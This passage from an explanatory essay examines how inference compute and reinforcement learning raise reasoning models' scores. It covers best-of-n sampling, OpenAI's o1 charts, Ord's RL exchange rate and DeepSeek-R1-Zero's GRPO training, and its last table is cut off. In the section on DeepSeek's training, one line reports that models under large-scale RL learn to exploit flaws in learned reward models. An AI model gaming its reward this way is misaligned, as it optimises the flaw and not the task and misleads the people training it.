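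Coverage grew regularly enough that, for most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit it with c ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are both negative, so that c climbs towards 1. Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. Pythia-160M's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Some of that gain may be lucky guessing, since many answers in MATH are small numbers. On CodeContests, where an answer has to be a working program, all the Pythia models stayed at zero. The researchers also read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from the stronger Llama model and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them, including on problems that the model rarely solved. A better method of choosing among answers would therefore have had valid reasoning to look for.

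Researchers later compared base and RL-trained models by pass@k with very large k, where lucky guesses can matter a great deal. A similar question had come up earlier, when Cobbe and colleagues found that single guesses kept improving during fine-tuning while the share of problems solved within 100 guesses fell sharply.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The compute used for extra attempts could instead be used to run a larger model. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal inference compute, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH and GSM8K, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The five-attempt result again relied on the benchmark's grading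 tests to choose among the attempts.

Giving every question the same number of attempts wastes compute, because easy questions don't need many and hopeless ones don't benefit from more. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the usefulness of both parallel sampling and sequential revision depended heavily on how hard the question was for the model. Choosing the method and the amount of compute for each question was more than four times as compute-efficient as plain best-of-n. At equal total compute, a smaller model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times its size, but only on problems where the smaller model already had some success. Their revision method used a model trained to revise, so that part of the work also depended on training.

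Two papers from 2025 made the same point with more models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model using a well-chosen strategy outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, and that the best strategy depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no strategy was best in every case. But when they used the best strategy for each type of model, performance kept rising with more compute.

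### The method in 2026

Developers now apply the same techniques to models that already reason at length, and selection is still the weak part. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read up to 16 candidate solutions and pick the best one, rewarding it for picking a correct one. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the untrained model got 25.0% with one attempt. A vote over eight attempts also got 25.0%, the trained picker got 36.3%, and a perfect picker would have got 53.3%. On two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained picker beat the vote by only 0.7 to 2.0 points, depending on the year and on which Qwen3 model wrote the candidates. RL can improve the choice between answers without changing the model that writes them, and this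 is a third way for training to make inference compute more useful.

The broadest recent test is SELF-POT, a benchmark from October 2026 that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* They gave five low-cost models up to four times the token allowance of a single answer and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger, more expensive model, answering once. The 350 tasks cover mathematics, programming, workflows in simulated apps, and command-line work. The researchers fixed the test set before the runs and counted every call toward the token allowance, including the calls that choose between answers.

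The two-answer method submits the majority answer in mathematics and the program that passes more of the public examples in programming. In the three-answer method, the model reads its three answers and chooses one. In the revision method, which only two of the models ran, the model criticises and rewrites its answer. The table gives percentage scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five models in most of the tests, and includes its best result from any of the larger budgets. The last two columns give the average change, in percentage points, across the models that ran each method.

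| Tasks | Flash, once | Flash, larger budget | Opus 5.5, once | All models, two answers | All models, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 95.0 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| Programming (100) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | +6.2 | −8.6 |
| App workflows (160) | 48.7 | 51.2 | 92.5 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
| Command line (30) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Flash's gain in mathematics is six problems out of 60, which is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031) but not after Yang and colleagues correct for their 44 comparisons. The average gain of 4.0 points across the five models is somewhat more certain, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. The tiny gain from two answers means little, because the second answer can't outvote the first. Flash with three answers and a judge also cost more than Opus, at 17.6 cents per problem against 10.3, though off-peak prices would halve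 Flash's cost.

The fall in programming came almost entirely from selection. Across the five models, 457 of the 500 sets of three programs contained a correct one, but the models submitted only 376 correct programs. The judging step often returned no usable choice, which counted as a failure. This accounted for 27 of the 33 problems on which GLM-5 wrote a correct program but didn't submit it. Yang and colleagues then tried other ways of choosing among the saved programs. Submitting the first available program whenever judging failed gave 437 correct submissions and changed the average result from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 3.6. Choosing by the public examples instead of the judge gave 453 and used less compute. In mathematics the judge usually returned a choice, but sometimes a wrong one. Qwen3-Next wrote a correct answer to 38 problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30.

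The workflow results are harder to interpret. Actions in an app can't be undone, so the models drafted several plans and carried out only one. Flash went from completing 78 of 160 tasks to completing 82, at about two cents per task both times, so it used hardly any extra compute. Some of the other models rarely got as far as carrying out a plan, and MiniMax M2.5 failed before that stage in 159 of 160 tasks. These results are therefore little evidence of how much a working version of the method would add. When Flash instead used the budget to review its own progress every two steps, it completed only 55 tasks.

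All five low-cost models are reasoning models, so SELF-POT provides results only for the RL-trained row of a four-cell comparison. The gap between Flash and Opus can't fill in the row without RL training, because the two models come from different companies and differ in pre-training and much else besides RL.

### Many short attempts and one long chain

The inference claim, that more computation per question helps, was well supported by 2022. Sampling many answers and choosing one had raised models' scores on mathematics and programming without changing their weights, even for models that had never had RL for reasoning. The claim was therefore not new when OpenAI made its announcement in 2024.

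These experiments divided the compute among separate attempts. Each of Minerva's attempts could be at most 512 tokens long, so 64 attempts could total nearly 33,000 tokens, as much as a reasoning model might write in one chain of thought, but no attempt could build on another or correct it. The models did make some use of sequential inference. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without written steps, its score on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. But they also observed that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable, because the model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors. For such a model, starting again is a better use of tokens than continuing. The sampling results don't show that a model could keep going for tens of thousands of tokens, notice a mistake and recover from it.

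## OpenAI's o1 charts and the models that followed

By 2024, researchers had raised models' scores by having them make many separate attempts at a question. OpenAI presented o1 as a model that could make better use of one long attempt. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. The announcement's evidence about compute was a pair of small charts, and much of the later argument about how reasoning models improve depends on how people read those charts.

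### The two panels

Both panels show o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question invitational exam for strong high-school math students in the United States. The horizontal axis is RL training compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. OpenAI wrote that o1's performance "consistently improves with more reinforcement learning" and "with more time spent thinking".

The inference panel is easier to interpret. If every point comes from the same trained model, only the thinking time varies, and the rising scores support the inference claim. OpenAI did not explain how it made the model think for more or less time.

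The training panel varies the amount of RL. To isolate the effect of RL, OpenAI would have had to keep the number of thinking tokens the same at every point, and it did not say that it had. It said it ran its evaluations at o1's "maximal test-time compute setting" unless it specified otherwise, but even if that applies to the chart, a maximum setting doesn't fix how much a model writes. If o1 wrote longer chains of thought as training went on, the panel combines the effects of more RL and more inference compute.

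The headline scores also mix the effects of reinforcement-learning training and inference compute. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o 9.3% (OpenAI's text gives 12% for GPT-4o and doesn't explain the difference). OpenAI also reported scores for a majority vote over 64 answers, which allows a limited comparison of the two models, each with a single answer and with a vote.

| | One answer | Vote over 64 answers | Gain from voting |
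|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 12.1 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 8.9 |

In percentage points, voting helped o1 about twice as much as GPT-4o, but it multiplied their odds of a correct answer by similar factors, 1.7 for o1 and 1.5 for GPT-4o. So o1's training did little to change the value of voting. GPT-4o also remained far below o1 with voting, although 64 of its short answers may have used less compute than 64 of o1's long ones. The table doesn't show how much GPT-4o would have gained from one much longer chain of thought, which is what the training claim is about.

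OpenAI combined the older sampling methods with o1's long chains of thought. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised o1's AIME score to 93%. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming, sampled many programs per problem and submitted 50 of them. This system scored 213 points, compared with the average of 156 it would have scored if the 50 programs had been chosen at random.

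### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Both compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes up as much room as going from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If b is 30 and a model scores 20% with 1 unit of compute, it reaches 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100. The first 30 points cost 9 extra units and the next 30 cost 90.

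Ord discussed these charts in an essay published by Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). People are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a straight line represents exponential growth in the thing measured. These charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to produce steady gains in score. The line looks like healthy progress but represents sharply diminishing returns. It also can't stay straight, because no model can score above 100%, and it is usually the middle of an S-shaped curve.

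A straight line is weak evidence that a model reasons well. Ord pointed out that the coverage curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, which used only repeated sampling, look about as straight between 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force but thought OpenAI's data provided little evidence for this.

These charts are more informative when they compare two models over the same range of compute. If the better model's line is the other model's line shifted to the left, the better model reaches each score with a constant factor less compute. Both models still gain equally from each tenfold increase in compute, so there is no interaction between training and inference. If the better model's line is steeper, that model gains more from extra inference, as the training claim predicts. A higher plateau also means that extra compute keeps helping the better model after it has stopped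 helping the other.

The first results for OpenAI's next model, o3, did not meet the condition about overlapping ranges. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored up to 88% and o1 up to 32%. But the smallest o3 run used over 10 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the largest used over 1,000 times as much, at about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably better for the same money, but the chart was not enough to establish that.

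### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used the slopes of the two o1 panels to compare the value of the two kinds of compute. Each panel spans about 100x, or two tenfold increases. In the inference panel, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. In the training panel, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

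At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, a 60-point rise takes 60 / 16.5 = 3.64 such increases, or about 4,300x more compute (10^3.64). Ord describes the training slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. At exactly half, it is 15 points per tenfold increase, so the same rise takes four increases, or 10,000x. His rule of thumb is that scaling RL by 10,000x gives the same gain as scaling inference by 100x, and that 10x more RL is equivalent to about 3x more inference (the square root of 10 is 3.2).

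The difference between 4,300x and 10,000x comes from 1.5 points of slope. If the rise in the training panel were 40 points instead of 33, the answer would be 1,000x, and if it were 28 points, about 19,000x. The rule that 10x more RL is worth 3x more inference is much less sensitive to the size of the rise, since a 40-point rise would only change the 3x to between 4x and 5x.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) raises this kind of objection, finding it hard to draw strong conclusions from slopes that Ord read off a few points on a chart whose compute axes have no numbers. The small number of points is a bigger problem than the unnumbered axes. A slope needs only relative amounts of compute, and Ord reproduces a later version of the chart in which OpenAI labelled the axes with these, confirming the range of about 100x. The absolute amounts matter for working out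 how much further a developer can afford to increase compute.

The inference slope has more support than the training slope. Ord finds about the same rise, from 20% to 80% as inference compute increases 100-fold, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems and for several OpenAI models on the first version of ARC-AGI. He acknowledges that some models and benchmarks level off earlier or have a different slope, often a worse one. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the relation between inference compute and performance differs between model families, which they attribute to post-training. They say some models can sustain long, coherent reasoning and benefit from it on hard problems, while others do best with short reasoning. The short-reasoning models are commonly trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, or with similar methods.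 If they are right, the choice of RL method changes the inference slope, which would be the kind of interaction the training claim predicts. However, model families also differ in many other ways that this comparison doesn't control for.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord checked the exchange rate against OpenAI's later models. A chart in the o3 launch video shows AIME accuracy over three tenfold steps of RL for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy climbs from about 26% to 88% over the four steps, an average of 15.5 points per step. This agrees well with the first chart but has the same weakness, because OpenAI (2025) wrote at o3's launch that it had added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". If the higher points on the curve also used more thinking, the slope overstates what RL adds at a fixed reasoning length.

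His next check avoids this problem by comparing o1 and o3 at several token counts. If the exchange rate holds, o3's 10x increase in RL should let it reach any given score with about a third of o1's tokens. Ord measured a gap of about 3x between their lines. This is consistent with OpenAI's launch page, which reports that o3 did better than o1 at equal latency and cost. But OpenAI may have changed the training problems, the algorithm or the underlying model between o1 and o3, so the extra RL compute may explain only part of the reduction in tokens.

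GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Ord says this would fit a further 10x increase in RL. The result can't confirm his exchange rate, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received, and a different increase with a different rate would fit equally well.

The gap between o1 and o3 also bears on the training claim. A threefold reduction in tokens at every score means that o3's line is o1's line moved to the left, with the same slope. On that reading, the later RL made each token more useful but did not increase the points gained from using ten times as many. This conclusion doesn't cover the first round of RL, which turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, because o1 had already been through it. It also doesn't cover token budgets at which o1's scores had levelled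 off and o3's were still rising.

### When answers lengthen during training

OpenAI has not published the length of o1's answers during training, but two other companies described in 2026 how length changed in their own runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason through RL, with no earlier exposure to reasoning examples. The model's score on AIME 2025 rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Over the same period, Microsoft AI doubled the limit on answer length four times, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The team started with a low limit to save compute, because the model rarely needed long answers while it was still weak.

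The model could use less than the length limit allowed, and Microsoft AI also penalised long answers until the last stage. The penalty was larger on problems the model usually got right, so it had the most freedom to write at length on hard ones. Even so, the curve doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The team also restarted the run several times, sometimes from a newer version of the base model that it had first trained to imitate answers from earlier in the run. MAI-Thinking-1 did improve, ending at 97.0% on AIME 2025, but the rising line combines the effects of more RL, more room for reasoning and better base models.

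RL training doesn't always make answers longer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes an RL run that rewarded correct answers and penalised thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer. Once the penalty took effect, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Its answers then lengthened again and its scores rose further. In the middle phase, RL reduced the inference compute needed per solution, so a curve of score against training would understate what RL achieved.

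Growing length is also a possible explanation for why the slope for RL is only half the slope for inference. Suppose the average answer gets longer in proportion to the number of training steps, as happened roughly in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each step then costs more than the one before, because RL training consists largely of generating answers. The total cost of s steps is proportional to

1 + 2 + 3 + … + s ≈ s² / 2

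so 100 times more compute pays for only 10 times more steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount for each tenfold increase in compute. More generally, if length grows as s^k, the slope against compute is the slope against steps divided by k + 1.

Very long answers make this worse. The compute needed for full attention, which relates each token to all earlier ones, grows with the square of the answer's length, as *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) explains. In the paper's programming experiments, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of answer length during RL, but when answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 A100 graphics processors, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. If attention dominated the compute throughout training as answers lengthened, 100 times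 more compute would allow fewer than 5 times more steps. The researchers stopped lengthening the answers and used parallel attempts at inference instead.

The explanation complicates Ord's reading. If 100 times more RL compute means 10 times more steps, it also means answers 10 times as long. In the inference panel, thinking 10 times longer adds 30 points. The training panel rises only 33 points in total, so longer answers could account for nearly all of that gain, leaving about 3 points for RL at a fixed length.

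That is hard to reconcile with the comparison of o1 and o3, where 10x more RL raised scores about as much as 3x more tokens. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that 10x of RL added about 15 points at equal answer length. Perhaps o1's answers didn't lengthen that much during the part of training shown in the panel, in which case the half slope needs another explanation. Or perhaps much of o3's advantage came from better methods and data. A plot of o1's average answer length during training would help a lot in deciding between these explanations.

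Meta's charts can mislead in a related way. They show Muse Spark's accuracy on its training problems growing roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, with smooth gains on problems outside the training set. But steps are a poor measure of compute when the compute per step changes. If answer length grew in proportion to the number of steps, the same results would look half as steep when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so Meta's slopes are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

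### How much the slope depends on the recipe

Epoch AI objects to the 10,000x figure mainly because better algorithms can change the return on RL. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL early on, when it was a small fraction of the cost of training. Epoch AI expects companies have since made RL considerably more efficient, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

As evidence, it cites Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing RL. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out from the training set, drawing 16 answers to each. They then fitted this curve:

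R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the RL compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is.

The recipe affected both the steepness and the ceiling of the fitted curve. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised one recipe's fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The best combination, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61% and beat reconstructions of the recipes from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax.

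Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope in OpenAI's training panel would make RL compute as productive as inference compute, so a 60-point rise would take about 100x more RL compute instead of 10,000x. The exchange rate evidently depends on the RL method. But Epoch AI warns that these experiments were much smaller than the training of o1 and o3. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's method in 2024 was closer to GRPO or to ScaleRL.

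Under the fitted formula, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, or only about 4x in one set of ScaleRL runs, where B was about 2. But with the same recipe, model and data, no amount of further RL would lift the pass rate to 80%, because that is above the curve's ceiling. A straight line fitted to only part of the curve would also misstate the gains from RL over a longer range, making them look far too large if fitted to the steep middle and far too small if fitted to the flat end.

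Khatri and colleagues kept inference compute closer to constant than most researchers do. They usually limited the chain of thought to 12,288 tokens and cut off longer ones by inserting a message that time was up. Their rising curves are therefore better evidence than OpenAI's training panel that RL improves a model without ever-longer answers, although answers could still lengthen below the limit. When they raised the total generation length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. This suggests that RL and longer thinking reinforce each other, but it isn't a clean test, because a model trained with a higher limit can also write longer answers when tested.

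Their predictions were accurate over short extrapolations. They correctly predicted the curve of their longest run up to 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 50,000. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run stayed accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations cover a factor of two to three, whereas Ord's 10,000x figure extends a slope measured over 100x in one panel and, if the o3 curve is comparable, over the full 10,000x in another.

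Later work has not settled on one law. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show mathematically why both S-shaped and straight-line fits can approximate an RL run over a limited range. When they used early training to predict later scores, how reliable the predictions were depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have reported different relationships, including pass rates that level off and errors that fall as a power of compute.

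### Fewer tokens for the same score

In his argument about cost, Ord assumes that RL improves performance mainly through longer chains of thought, which users then pay for on every question. Epoch AI agrees that this is largely how RL makes harder tasks possible, but argues that the expense need not last, because the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly.

Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million tokens to get a similar score. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of roughly 3. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the same capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year.

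Some of this is the effect Ord measured between o1 and o3. By his measure, a model would need about 74 times more RL (8.6 squared) to use 8.6 times fewer tokens. But GPT-5.2 differs from o4-mini in more than RL, and its higher price per token suggests it may be a larger model. Epoch AI lists several other causes of falling costs. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor. Hardware and the software that runs the models have also become more efficient.

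A developer that attempts longer tasks each year can face rising costs at the frontier even as last year's tasks become cheap. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time* reports that, among problems the models solved, solution length grew roughly as a power of problem size, and that larger models in the family it studied used almost as many tokens as smaller ones. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may somewhat overstate the savings, since small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

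### Ord's forecast for RL

In November 2025, Ord predicted that scaling RL another 10x or 100x could give developers perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, but that further scaling would then require large increases in total training compute. His reasoning depends on how much compute RL uses relative to pre-training. Khatri and colleagues estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. Starting from that level, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about a third. The table shows how this changes as RL grows, with pre-training compute set at 1.

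| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate o1 and o3. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had reached the third row. At his exchange rate, each row improves the model as much as giving it about three times as many tokens. That improvement raises the cost of training by 9% in the second row and by 450% in the fourth.

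That is a steep rise in cost, but the fourth row could still be cheaper overall for a company with many users. Tripling the tokens adds about twice the original cost of inference, while moving from the third row to the fourth adds 4.5 times the original cost of training. The extra RL is therefore cheaper if the company will spend more than about twice as much running the model as it spent training it. This calculation ignores the cost of any longer answers that the extra RL encourages.

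Benchmark scores have continued to rise since Ord's forecast, but this doesn't show whether he was right. A higher score can come from RL compute, inference compute, better RL methods or a better base model. Meta, for example, says its new pre-training methods reach the same capability with less than a tenth of the compute that its earlier Llama 4 Maverick needed. A better base model would raise Muse Spark's scores even if additional RL no longer helped. Ord's forecast also allowed for up to 100x more RL, and developers rarely disclose how much they have used.

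A proper test would plot scores against tokens for successive models over the same range of token budgets, and state how much RL each model had received. The 2026 reports from Meta and Microsoft AI don't allow this comparison, because Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1 are each the first model in a new line. The reports show that scores were still rising with the logarithm of RL training at both companies, but they don't show how much compute each further gain took compared with pre-training, which is the figure needed to assess Ord's forecast.

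## Long chains of thought with and without reinforcement learning: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and s1

Two experiments from January 2025 are much better documented than o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made s1 by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 worked solutions, without using RL. Both models write long chains of thought and score far above the models they started from.

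### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero and its more polished successor, R1. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. They prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers, without specifying how to reason or for how long.

Simple rules gave each attempt one reward for a correct result and another for using the markers properly. A program checked the result by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these problems because it had found that, in large-scale RL, models learn to exploit the reward models' flaws.

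The update rule was GRPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier in connection with reasoning length. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer gets a score called an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages an answer. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. PPO, an older algorithm, usually trains a second network of about the same size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model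 and penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and about 16 answers to each question, so the model learned from about 5.3 million answers. This took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero and R1 together at $294,000, so Todd's guess of $1 million for the RL stage was too high.

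### Accuracy and length rose together

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote raised the final score to 86.7%. The paper's chart labels this a vote over 16 answers, while its appendix describes votes over 64. Guo and colleagues plot a steady rise in average answer length over the same period. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the change by running the base model and the finished R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions.

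| | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer (%) | 15.6 | 77.9 |
| Length of correct answers on MATH (characters) | 621 | 4,965 |
| Length of wrong answers on MATH (characters) | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Both kinds of answer became about eight times longer, although nobody had told the model to write more or rewarded it for doing so. Longer attempts presumably succeeded more often, so the updates favoured them. This is good evidence that RL can lead a model to use more inference compute. But the 62-point gain on AIME also reflects the extra tokens. Separating the effect of training from the effect of length would require scores for R1-Zero at the base model's answer length and for the base model at R1-Zero's.

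At step 8,200 of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. If the jump was as sudden as this description suggests, the weights had little time to change, and at least part of it was probably a direct effect of allowing longer reasoning. The jump also fits poorly with the paper's claim that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

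The same pattern appears in a smaller run with a fixed token limit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 AIME problems with at most 8,192 tokens per answer. Accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%, and average answer length doubled from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The base model used only 40% of the limit on average, so giving both models the same limit did not come close to equalizing their inference compute.

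Guo and colleagues come closest to equalising compute when they compare R1 with GPT-4o on mathematics competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 output tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though 16 answers use about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. So the total number of tokens can't explain R1's advantage. However, GPT-4o isn't R1's base model, and voting is only one way to use 11,400 tokens. The comparison doesn't test how GPT-4o would perform with a single chain of that length.

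Longer answers alone don't guarantee better scores. DeepSeek first tried RL on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Guo and colleagues concluded that how well RL from a base model works depends heavily on how capable that model already is.

The content of the longer answers is also less new than it first appeared. Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero stops partway through a solution to re-evaluate it, and they report that the number of reflective words, such as "verify" and "mistake", rose to five to seven times its initial level during training. Liu and colleagues found similar passages in the base model's answers before any RL. R1-Zero produced them more often, but they did not reliably help. In a comparison of 100 answers per question, those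 with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it on nearly half of the questions.

### A bias toward long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the growth in length reflected better reasoning. In its original published form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 8,000, each token contributes −0.00058 in the short answer and −0.00007 in the long one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less when a wrong answer is longer, and reinforces each token more when a correct answer is shorter.

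They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives a similar account and finds that training on incorrect answers contributes significantly to longer outputs. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than with correct answers alone.

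The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. With 16 answers per question, a question with one correct answer counts about twice as much as a question with eight.

Liu and colleagues compared the original GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With the original GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy. The loss function had therefore caused some needless lengthening, but some lengthening remained after the correction. The fix is now routine, and *What Broke & Why* (2026),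 a practical guide to RL for language models, recommends it when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

It is less clear how much of R1-Zero's lengthening the bias explains. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and does not divide by length, but the training code may have differed. The results on MATH also fit the bias poorly, because it should shorten correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew by the same factor as its wrong ones. Some of that growth could come from R1-Zero solving harder questions than the base model, since these need longer solutions, but even the base model's failed attempts averaged only 1,039 characters. The bias might still lengthen correct answers indirectly, if the model learns to ramble in wrong answers and then does the same in correct ones.

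Other parts of the loss affect length too. Guo and colleagues note that the usual form of PPO applies its penalty for drift at every token, which may keep answers from growing longer. Accuracy seems less sensitive to such details. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only correct or only incorrect answers and reached the same conclusions about performance with the original and the corrected loss. Answer length during RL is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a model has learned.

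The starting score is also unreliable, because it depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular base model for imitations of R1-Zero, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question. It averaged 26.5% with the standard Qwen prompt format and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Their RL-trained version, Oat-Zero-7B, averaged 51.4%, a gain of 25 points over the Qwen-format score and 13 points over the question-only score. Much of the apparent gain from RL in such runs may come from the model learning to cope with an unfamiliar prompt.

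On the same benchmarks, a comparison between models can depend strongly on the token limit. The table gives the average scores of four 7-billion-parameter models. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Oat-Zero-7B have the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to imitate R1's answers.

| Model | Training | Limit of 3,000 tokens | Limit of 8,000 tokens |
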